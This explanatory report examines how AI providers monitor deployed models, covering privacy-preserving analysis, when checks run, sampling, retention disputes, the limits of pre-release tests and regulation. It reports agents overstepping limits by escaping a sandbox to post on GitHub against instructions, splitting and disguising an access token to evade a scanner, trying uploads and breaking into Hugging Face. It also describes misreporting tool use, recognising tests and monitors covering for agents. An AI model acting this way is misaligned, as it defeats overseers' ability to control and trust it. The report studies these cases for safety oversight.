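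When used for research, Clio has four layers of privacy protection. Models are told to omit private information when they describe conversations and when they summarise groups of them. The system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes summaries that still contain private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private information reached the final summaries. The audit does not provide a mathematical guarantee, which would be hard to give for free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, challenges the claim that the layers are sufficient.

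When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off the minimum group size and the final check for private information. Authorised staff can then trace the results back to individual accounts. If the results were completely anonymous, Anthropic could detect a spam network but not remove it.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outside groups in a pilot. Anthropic reports that groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote questions, and Claude answered them for every conversation. The researchers received only the resulting categories and the percentage of conversations in each.

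A badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind them. Anthropic's own teams revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups tested theirs on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading results on the real data. Some categories revealed violations of Anthropic's rules. Anthropic shared most of these categories with the researchers, but altered or removed those that described how users had got around its safeguards. It routinely passes the aggregated data on such violations to its Safeguards team for review.

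## When a check happens and how much traffic it covers

A provider can run a monitor before the model starts to answer, while it is generating the answer, before an agent's action takes effect, or afterwards. An early check can prevent more harm, but it relies on less evidence and usually makes someone wait.

| When the check runs | Delay | Harm it can still prevent | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
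| Before generation | The first token waits for the verdict | Anything the answer would have contributed | A harmless request gets no answer |
| During streaming | None, or a short hold on each group of tokens | The rest of the answer | The answer breaks off halfway |
| Before an action | The agent pauses at each checked action | The action and its consequences | The task stalls, or a person has to approve the step |
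| After the fact | None | Later steps and repeat attempts | Reviewers' time, and perhaps a wrongly suspended account |

### What the delays amount to

On the idealised H100, a monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 32 milliseconds to read a 2,000-token prompt and 5 more to produce a one-word verdict, a delay few users would notice. If the monitor first writes 300 tokens of reasoning, users wait almost a second and a half longer. A probe adds almost no delay. The provider can hide some of the monitor's delay by generating the answer while the monitor runs and holding it back until the verdict arrives, but it then pays for answers it discards.

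A check on the prompt alone can't take the answer into account, so the exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues built scores the prompt first, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the model generates them. Prompt caching limits the compute this takes.

Suppose a model generates 100 tokens per second and the monitor runs after every 50. If the server displays the text immediately, the user may read 50 unchecked tokens before the monitor stops the answer. Holding each group of tokens until the monitor clears it delays the first words by at least half a second.

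With agents, the delay depends on the number of actions. The coding agents that Zhu and colleagues measured used tools 10.8 times per request on average. If every tool use waited two seconds for a text monitor, the average request would take about 22 seconds longer. The busiest one per cent of requests, with 113 or more tool uses, would each take at least 3 minutes 46 seconds longer.

False alarms also add up over the course of a request. If the monitor wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions, and the errors are independent, it interrupts about one in ten requests that involve 11 tool uses and about two in three that involve 113. A developer can reduce both problems by making the agent wait only before actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending data or deleting files. In the customer records example, the agent could copy the folder immediately but would have to wait before sending it.

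### Why cheap monitors run live

A live monitor usually has to run on every call, so even a small cost or delay matters. A monitor that runs later can take minutes on one case and read the whole trajectory, including how the task ended. It can also be cheaper per token, because the provider can wait until there is enough work to fill a large batch.

Microsoft filters prompts and answers in real time for the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud. A separate system looks for signs of recurring abuse and, when it finds them, may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. AI models review the sample by default, and people help when necessary.

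An expensive monitor can also run live if it handles only a few calls. If a probe sends 5.5% of calls to a classifier that takes one second, the average delay across all calls is 55 milliseconds, though the few users whose calls reach the classifier wait the full second.

There is no agreed standard for how often to check. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their paper, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, lists among the field's open questions how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring.

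### What sampling can find

A provider can save money by checking only a random sample of calls. Suppose it checks a share s of all calls with a perfect detector, and one actor makes k harmful calls. The chance of missing any one of them is 1 − s, and the chance of missing all of them is (1 − s)^k. Therefore:

probability of catching the actor = 1 − (1 − s)^k

| Share of calls checked | 1 harmful call | 10 harmful calls | 100 harmful calls | 300 harmful calls |
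|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 25.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 95.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A 1% sample will probably catch someone who tries hundreds of versions of a forbidden request, but it will miss 99 out of 100 people who try only once. Even against someone persistent, it does little to prevent harm, because on average 99 harmful calls go through before the provider checks one.

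Real detectors also miss some harmful calls. If the detector recognises only half of the harmful calls it reads, and its misses are random, the chance of catching an actor who makes 300 calls falls from 95% to 78%. If it always misses a particular kind of request, the actor can keep making that kind of request indefinitely without being caught.

Whether a provider samples calls, trajectories or accounts also affects what it catches. If an agent copies customer records in one call and sends them in another, a 1% sample of calls includes both steps only once in 10,000 cases. A 1% sample of whole trajectories includes both once in 100. A provider could instead sample 1% of accounts and read each one's full history, but the chance of catching a given actor would then be 1%, however many harmful calls the actor made.

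Random sampling works well for measuring how common misuse is. A 1% sample of 100 million daily exchanges contains a million. If 100 in every million are harmful, the sample has about 100 harmful exchanges, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Providers can add targeted checks to find individual actors. Under one of its arrangements for business customers, OpenAI may keep both flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated safety review.

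### How many reviewers a flag rate requires

Anthropic's classifier for weapons-related requests flagged about 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate, a service with 100 million exchanges a day would produce 50,000 flags. If a person spent three minutes on each, the work would take 2,500 hours a day, or about 310 reviewers working eight hours each. Covering weekends with reviewers who work five days a week would raise the total to about 440, before allowing for holidays and training. Anthropic's system refuses requests automatically, so it doesn't need a person to decide each case.

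Three minutes may be enough to review a chat, but not an agent's work. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about six hours to read the context of the median coding call in Zhu and colleagues' data, so people reviewing agents rely on a monitor to pick out suspicious passages.

Most flags will be wrong if misuse is rare. Suppose one exchange in a million is harmful, which makes 100 a day, and the monitor catches 90 of them. Only 90 of the 50,000 flags are correct, or 0.18%. Reviewers spend about 28 hours per real case, and a reviewer who handles 160 flags a day sees one every three or four working days, so they could easily stop paying attention. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor catches the same share of them, 18% of the flags are correct.

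A second automated monitor can reduce the workload considerably. If it clears 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real cases, about 2,580 flags a day remain, which 16 reviewers can handle. The share of correct flags rises to about 3%. However, the second monitor also dismisses nine real cases a day that the first one found.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer or user intended. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company's strongest model at the time. It read everything each coding agent had read and done, including the agent's tool calls and chain of thought. More serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

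OpenAI was thus using its most expensive kind of monitor on almost all its internal traffic. This is practical because the monitor runs after the fact, so nobody waits for it, and because a company has far fewer employees than customers. If 10,000 employees each used a model 100 times as much as each of 100 million customers, internal use would still be 1% of customer use.

The monitor found agents that had disguised commands by encoding them, called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had not found any real cases of sabotage or scheming. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported independently, and others they had not reported. This is encouraging, but the test is limited because it leaves out any incident that both missed.

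A model that monitors agents built on the same model may have the same blind spots as the agents, or may cover for them. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the system agreed that this was a concern, and said the company checks each trajectory several times with different monitors, some of them older models.

The remaining 0.1% of traffic came mainly from custom or local set-ups. These gaps are more serious than missing the same share of calls at random, because an agent that always runs in an unmonitored set-up is never checked. If the gaps were random, an agent that misbehaved ten times would almost certainly be caught.

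A check within thirty minutes can stop an agent partway through a long task, but not an upload that finishes in seconds. OpenAI planned to move towards checking actions before they run. The March coverage figure applied only to coding, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in an evaluation. In August, OpenAI set a goal of covering all workloads connected to tools, including those in training and evaluation.

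### How long the text exists

A later check is possible only if someone has kept the text. The default periods differ from one provider to another:

- OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days (terms of November 2026).
- Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* (June 2026). If a classifier flags a chat as breaking the rules, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.
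- Google keeps the prompts, context and outputs of its Gemini API for 55 days, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring* (February 2026).

Anthropic's more recent *API and data retention* (November 2026) states that the company doesn't keep conversations by default, except for certain powerful models. The 30-day period therefore seems to be an upper limit, and Anthropic's monitors may not always have a month of text to search.

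Many business customers negotiate *zero data retention*, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after returning the response. Live monitors still work, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing monitors for these customers judge each interaction separately. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives an example of requests spread across conversations, from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then ask in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect.

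Similarly, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites attackers who send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt until one works. A provider might notice this attack by counting flags per account, without keeping any text. Counting would be much less useful in Houze's example, where the individual conversations might not raise any flags. Stored text also lets a provider search for an attack method it has only just learned about.

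Microsoft offers approved customers a similar option, under which it doesn't store their text for abuse monitoring or have people review it. Automated review may still happen while the model is answering, but Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review.

### The dispute over the strongest models

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring businesses to accept 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time. It kept the rule for their successors. In a risk report quoted by Axios, the company predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It still considered the rule essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests.

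Anthropic has since made exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention. Anthropic plans to move these customers to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Until then, live classifiers continue to check all traffic.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing uses automated systems to look for patterns across a customer's interactions. The text stays in storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a suspected problem, but its staff don't get the text unless the customer shares it.

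OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models. It can then store their text in encrypted logs, which people may review only if the law requires it. Where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. The two companies' policies are closer than they seemed in August, because both allow zero retention in some cases and want to monitor across requests.

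### Models sold through other companies

Many customers use a model through a cloud company instead of its developer, and the cloud company may be the only one with the text. Microsoft doesn't make customers' prompts available to OpenAI. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, stores and processes the data itself and doesn't share it with the models' developers, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* (November 2026). AWS keeps only classifier-flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models but all traffic for Fable 5 and 5.1, in both cases for up to 30 days. Eligible customers can get exemptions.

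These arrangements have changed quickly. When Fable 5 launched in June, AWS customers who used it had to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported. AWS now classes that data-sharing setting as legacy. In July, Google also required customers to share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, but Anthropic now says that retained data stays with the cloud company on both services.

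This keeps customers' data from being passed on, but it also divides the evidence among companies. Suppose each company investigates an account after ten flags. An actor who triggers eight flags on each of three services has 24 in total, but nobody investigates. If a developer publishes a model's weights, customers can run it on their own machines, and the developer has no traffic to monitor.

### Privacy law and the privacy objection

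Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, companies must have a legal basis for processing personal data and can keep it only as long as its purpose requires. A provider therefore can't keep every conversation indefinitely in case a future monitor finds something in it. US rules on health records restrict which services hospitals can use.

Customers may also need their data to stay in a particular region. Microsoft keeps a separate store for abuse monitoring in each region, and its reviewers for European deployments work in the European Economic Area. The law can require providers to keep more data. Because OpenAI must report apparent child sexual abuse material, it keeps images that its classifier flags for manual review, even for customers with zero retention.

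Customers have good reasons to object to retention even where it is legal. Prompts can contain medical records, legal advice or unpublished research, and attackers can steal stored data or courts can demand it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that a court in the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention, because it had never stored their data.

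Many companies declined to use Fable 5 because of Anthropic's rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, also refused to run its verified tests on the model, since doing so would have exposed the test's secret questions.

To limit the intrusion, Anthropic by default prevents all its staff from reading the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that the companies decide for themselves what counts as unsafe, and that text kept from employees may still be accessible to the company's software.

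The objection about software applies less to live monitoring, because a provider's computers have to process a prompt to answer it. It is more serious for stored text, which software can search again later for other purposes. Customer-controlled storage gives customers more power over such searches, but the monitoring software still has to decrypt the text to read it. When the two companies announced their plans, neither had published an independent audit of its design or addressed whether a court could obtain logs from a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company.

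## What pre-release tests and runtime oversight can each establish

Monitoring costs money, slows some answers and requires access to customers' data. Developers could avoid much of this if pre-release evaluation could show that a model was safe to use. People who treat runtime oversight as a separate task argue that evaluation can't show this, because developers run too few tests to find rare failures, real use differs from the tests, models may recognise a test, and conditions change after release. Researchers have partial replies to each argument.

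### Rare failures

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce that result less than 5% of the time. For n tests, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 30,000 failures a day on a service with 100 million daily calls.

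| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still possible (95% confidence) | Failures per day at that rate, with 100 million calls | Chance that the tests would have revealed a one-in-a-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 | 63% |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 | almost 100% |

A one-in-a-million failure would occur about 100 times a day on this service, but 10,000 tests have only a 1% chance of revealing it. To show that the service has at most one failure a day, the developer would need to run 300 million tests without a failure. Those tests would cost about as much as serving every customer for three days, and a person or a model would also have to grade each answer.

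These figures apply when the tests are a random sample of real calls and the graders recognise every failure. Developers rarely choose tests at random, and well-chosen tests can find rare failures in far fewer calls. Suppose a one-in-a-million failure happens only on one subject, which accounts for one call in a thousand. Within that subject, the failure rate is one in a thousand, so a developer who knows to test it would see about ten failures in 10,000 tests.

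A test can also measure how close a prompt came to causing a failure, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does. Because software picks tokens partly at random, a prompt that the model refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's *elicitation probability*. They can estimate it by generating many answers. Another method, which takes less computation, is to calculate from the model's token scores how likely it is to write a particular harmful sentence.

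Let p be the highest probability that any one prompt in a typical set elicits a harmful answer. Researchers found that −log₁₀ p shrinks by about the same proportion each time the set becomes ten times larger. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, −log₁₀ p has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about one in 460 and one in 60. A developer who has seen no harmful answers can therefore predict that a larger group of users will get some.

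In a test on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Forecasts for the most dangerous prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

The forecasts depend on only the ten highest values in the test set, so a few unusual prompts can distort them. They also rely on users sending the same kinds of prompts as the testers. The researchers checked their forecasts over increases of up to about 1,000-fold, but going from 10,000 tests to 100 million calls is a 10,000-fold increase.

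### Tests drawn from real use

The developers of an ordinary program can often define the range of possible inputs and sample from it. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for neural networks. To choose test inputs that represent the variety of real use, a developer would need an accurate model of that variety, which they consider as hard to build as a network that never fails on new data. They cite medical systems that found fewer polyps when the images came from a different clinic or had different lighting. They propose checking the system while it runs, so that the inputs it receives in real use serve as the test cases.

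A developer can also build tests from earlier real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, includes two sets of *Production Benchmarks*, one of which contains difficult conversations in which earlier models responded poorly. OpenAI warns that error rates on this set don't represent ordinary traffic.

The other set, a pilot, is meant to be representative. OpenAI took conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, and removed identifying details. It then had GPT-5.4 write a new final answer to each and graded the results automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's answers would comply with its policy on harassment. At that rate, a service that produces 100 million answers a day would produce about 46,600 that violate the policy, before any filtering.

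Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe this method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They first search the regenerated answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, then finalise their grading instructions and estimate how often each kind will occur. After release, they run the same graders on real traffic to check the predictions. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to deceiving users about tool use.

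When a misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. This comparison covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods measure. The simulation's predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many of the rates had barely changed, which favours that assumption. Among the 11 that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's estimate was closer to the actual rate for eight.

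The largest error was in the predicted rate of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 regenerate answers in its own production conversations. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

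Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the method can discover new problems. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later showed that their audit would have found it before release. This is only one example, found in hindsight, of a fairly common behaviour.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and services that keep changing. If the developer lets an unreleased model use the live versions, the test could cause the harm it is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to simulate the results of tool calls. They gave it the original trajectory, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services. Another model, used to distinguish real trajectories from simulated ones, mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close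 to chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these resources. The experiment covered only coding work by OpenAI's own employees.

Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. Predictions based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI data.

Simulation makes tests more representative, but it does little to help find rare failures. The researchers did not expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour if its rate was below about 3 in 100,000. On a service with 100 million calls a day, misbehaviour just below that rate would occur almost 3,000 times a day. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. The main study also excluded business customers, API traffic and conversations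 with attached files, so its rates may not apply to them.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests are also less informative if the model can tell them from real use, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the request seemed to come from a real need.

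Li and colleagues then calculated how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 50%. The results ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three closed developers scored highest in its family. They treat these figures as an upper bound, because a model that can judge whether it is being tested when asked may never consider it unprompted.

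Williams and colleagues looked for three signs of awareness in GPT-5.2:

| Sign of awareness | In conventional tests | In real ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that someone is testing its alignment | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model's reasoning considers how someone will grade or oversee it | 61.9–76.0% (alignment tests only) | 0.12% |

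The copy of the model often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". In simulated deployments, all three signs appeared at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Building tests from real conversations therefore seems to be the best available response, at least for chat.

Other figures suggest that the problem is serious in recent models, though each study measures it differently. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often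 mentioned being tested that the results would be unreliable.

A model can recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which awareness expressed in a model's reasoning had little effect on its behaviour, and another in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests in the two contexts. By contrast, Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its safety-relevant behaviour.

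An evaluator can't tell from the evidence which way to correct a result. A model that detects signs of a test might behave better because its actions may be checked, or worse because a simulation has no real consequences. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of ability.

Runtime oversight avoids part of this problem because it examines the behaviour that affects people. But a model may also realise that someone is monitoring it. For this reason, Rao and colleagues list the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour as a barrier to monitoring.

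### What changes after release

A pre-release test shows how a model behaves under the test's conditions. After release, those conditions change as customers connect new tools, the developer rewrites the *system prompt* (standing instructions that the software adds to each conversation), and people find new uses for the model.

These changes can matter as much as replacing the model. Williams and colleagues compared how much each misbehaviour rate varied while one model was in service with how much it changed from one model to the next. The median variation within a model's time in service was larger. They caution that updates to system prompts and other adjustments during that time complicate the comparison, but such updates are also among the reasons a developer's test results go out of date.

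Developers can regularly repeat their tests with recent conversations, which should account for gradual change. This helps less when a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't, because earlier conversations contain few situations that would reveal the new ability. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the method works in that case.

### OpenAI's long-running model

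OpenAI had such a case in 2026 and published an account of it that July. The company had built a general-purpose model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in mathematics. During limited, monitored internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured.

Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction in their sandbox. The new model often kept looking for a way around the restriction. In an internal evaluation, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's rules required entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules, spending an hour finding a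 weakness in the sandbox and then submitting its result on GitHub.

In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions from the server that ran an evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an access token, a piece of text that works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. It wrote in both its reasoning and its messages to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

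OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes:

- It built new evaluations from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session. The user then decides whether to let the model continue.
- It made it easier for users to see what the model had done in a long session.

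OpenAI checked the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low-severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which did nothing only because it timed out. OpenAI seems to have rated it more by its actual effect than by the harm it could have done.

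The company then restored limited internal access. When it published its account several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in that time.

OpenAI's account is good evidence that evaluations can miss important behaviour, since the company had little reason to invent failures. It is weaker evidence that the new safeguards work, because OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks it reran, how many actions the monitor caught or how often the monitor interrupted harmless work.

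It also gives some support to people who would rather improve the tests. The GitHub submission happened during an evaluation, although one meant to measure the model's research ability. Longer safety tests with similar restrictions might have revealed the same persistence before employees began using the model. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer also needs close monitoring and the ability to pause a model.

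### The case for testing first

A monitor may find a problem only after it has caused harm. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen it and used its method in their own entries. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot pause the model. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops called such models "impossible to retract".

Monitoring also shows only what people have already tried to do with a model. If nobody has asked it to help with a certain kind of cyberattack, a year of clean logs is no evidence about whether it could help. Evaluators can ask for that help directly, give the model tools and let it try many times. Their results are still a lower bound on the model's abilities, as OpenAI acknowledges for GPT-5.4, because more training, longer attempts or different tools might bring out others.

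Even so, a lower bound is useful if it comes early enough. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI recognised before release that Astra might reach the company's Critical level of cyber capability. It then required the model to pass alignment evaluations and a period of restricted use before more staff could use it as a coding agent.

Testers can also prepare questions with known answers. In live use, nobody may know whether an answer was right, and Rao and colleagues found that practitioners often lack reliable reference data. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues concede that runtime checks may be less robust than conventional tests because their criteria are hard to design. A low flag rate can mean that the model rarely fails or that the monitor doesn't detect the model's failures.

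Monitoring may also become harder as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is less useful to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Gaps in monitoring practice

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the study by Rao and colleagues in March 2026 as AI 800-4. The workshops took place online in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 people from universities, companies and civil society, and one for 157 members of a NIST consortium. The researchers started with 23 papers and found the rest by following references and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme, and the team did the same with extracts from the papers.

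Several of the problems they found limit how well monitoring can make up for gaps in testing:

- There are no agreed standards for what to measure, or for which methods to trust.
- Organisations struggle to detect *drift*, a gradual change in a system's inputs or performance.
- Logs are often scattered across many computers and companies, so nobody can easily reconstruct what happened.
- Some organisations have no plan for what to do when a monitor finds something unusual.
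- Companies have little incentive to report incidents, and no common system for sharing them.

Participants and papers also raised questions about which measurements can carry over from tests to live use and what should prompt a developer to retest a released model. NIST's *New Report*, an online summary of the study, adds that methods for detecting deceptive behaviour are underexplored.

The study collects expert opinion and doesn't measure how common or serious each problem is. The researchers reconstructed participants' remarks from notes. The workshops took place about a year before some of the monitoring systems that OpenAI and Anthropic now describe, so the findings may be a better guide to ordinary organisations than to the largest developers.

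### How testing and monitoring improve each other

Rao and colleagues recommend using findings from live use to make the next round of tests more realistic. OpenAI did this after its agents broke into Hugging Face, building an evaluation based partly on that incident. The evaluation gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. By the rule of three, if the evaluation had 100 cases, Astra's true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

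Evaluations built from incidents also lose value if the developer trains on similar examples, because the model may learn to handle those cases without becoming safer in general. OpenAI warns of this in two tests of GPT-5.4's resistance to hidden instructions, which share some data with the model's training. In September 2026 it similarly cautioned in the Astra system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

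Tests can in turn improve monitoring by showing a developer which behaviours to look for and providing labelled examples for setting a monitor's threshold. The monitor also needs testing before anyone relies on it. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues think this is usually easier than testing the model, because a monitor has a narrower task and gives a simple verdict. One way to test a monitor is to rerun past incidents, as OpenAI did, because the developer already knows what the monitor should catch.

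A developer that doesn't keep a customer's conversations can't use them to build pre-release tests, so the customers whose use is hardest to monitor over time may also be the ones its tests represent least well.

Testing a powerful agent can itself be dangerous. The harm to Hugging Face came from an evaluation that lacked adequate oversight. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra during development now alerts staff who can stop the work.

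## Where rules and practice draw the line between before and after release

Many rules for AI developers begin to apply at release, when people outside the company can first use a model. But a model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it, and after release someone else may be running it.

### What the laws count as release

The EU's AI Act defines *placing on the market* as making a model available in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission counts offering access through a programming interface, a chatbot or a download as placing a model on the market. It also counts internal use if the company needs the model to provide a product or service to others, or if the use affects people's rights in the EU. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, except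 for tests in real-world conditions.

The strictest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act describes these duties briefly, and a code of practice published in 2025 gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines *deploying* as making a model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Some duties don't depend on deployment. For example, a large developer's safety framework has to cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around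 its oversight. New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but gives companies less time to report incidents.

| Law or code | Status | Before release | At release and afterwards | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and keep the model secure | Serious incidents, without undue delay |
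| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Run lighter evaluations at chosen points in development | Send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model and monitor the model in use | Serious cybersecurity breaches, within 5 days |
| California | Binding since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days |
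| New York | Binding from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework | Publish a report on each new model | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The models worked as agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Most of the harmful activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to customers, accounted for less of it. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests to measure the models' full abilities.

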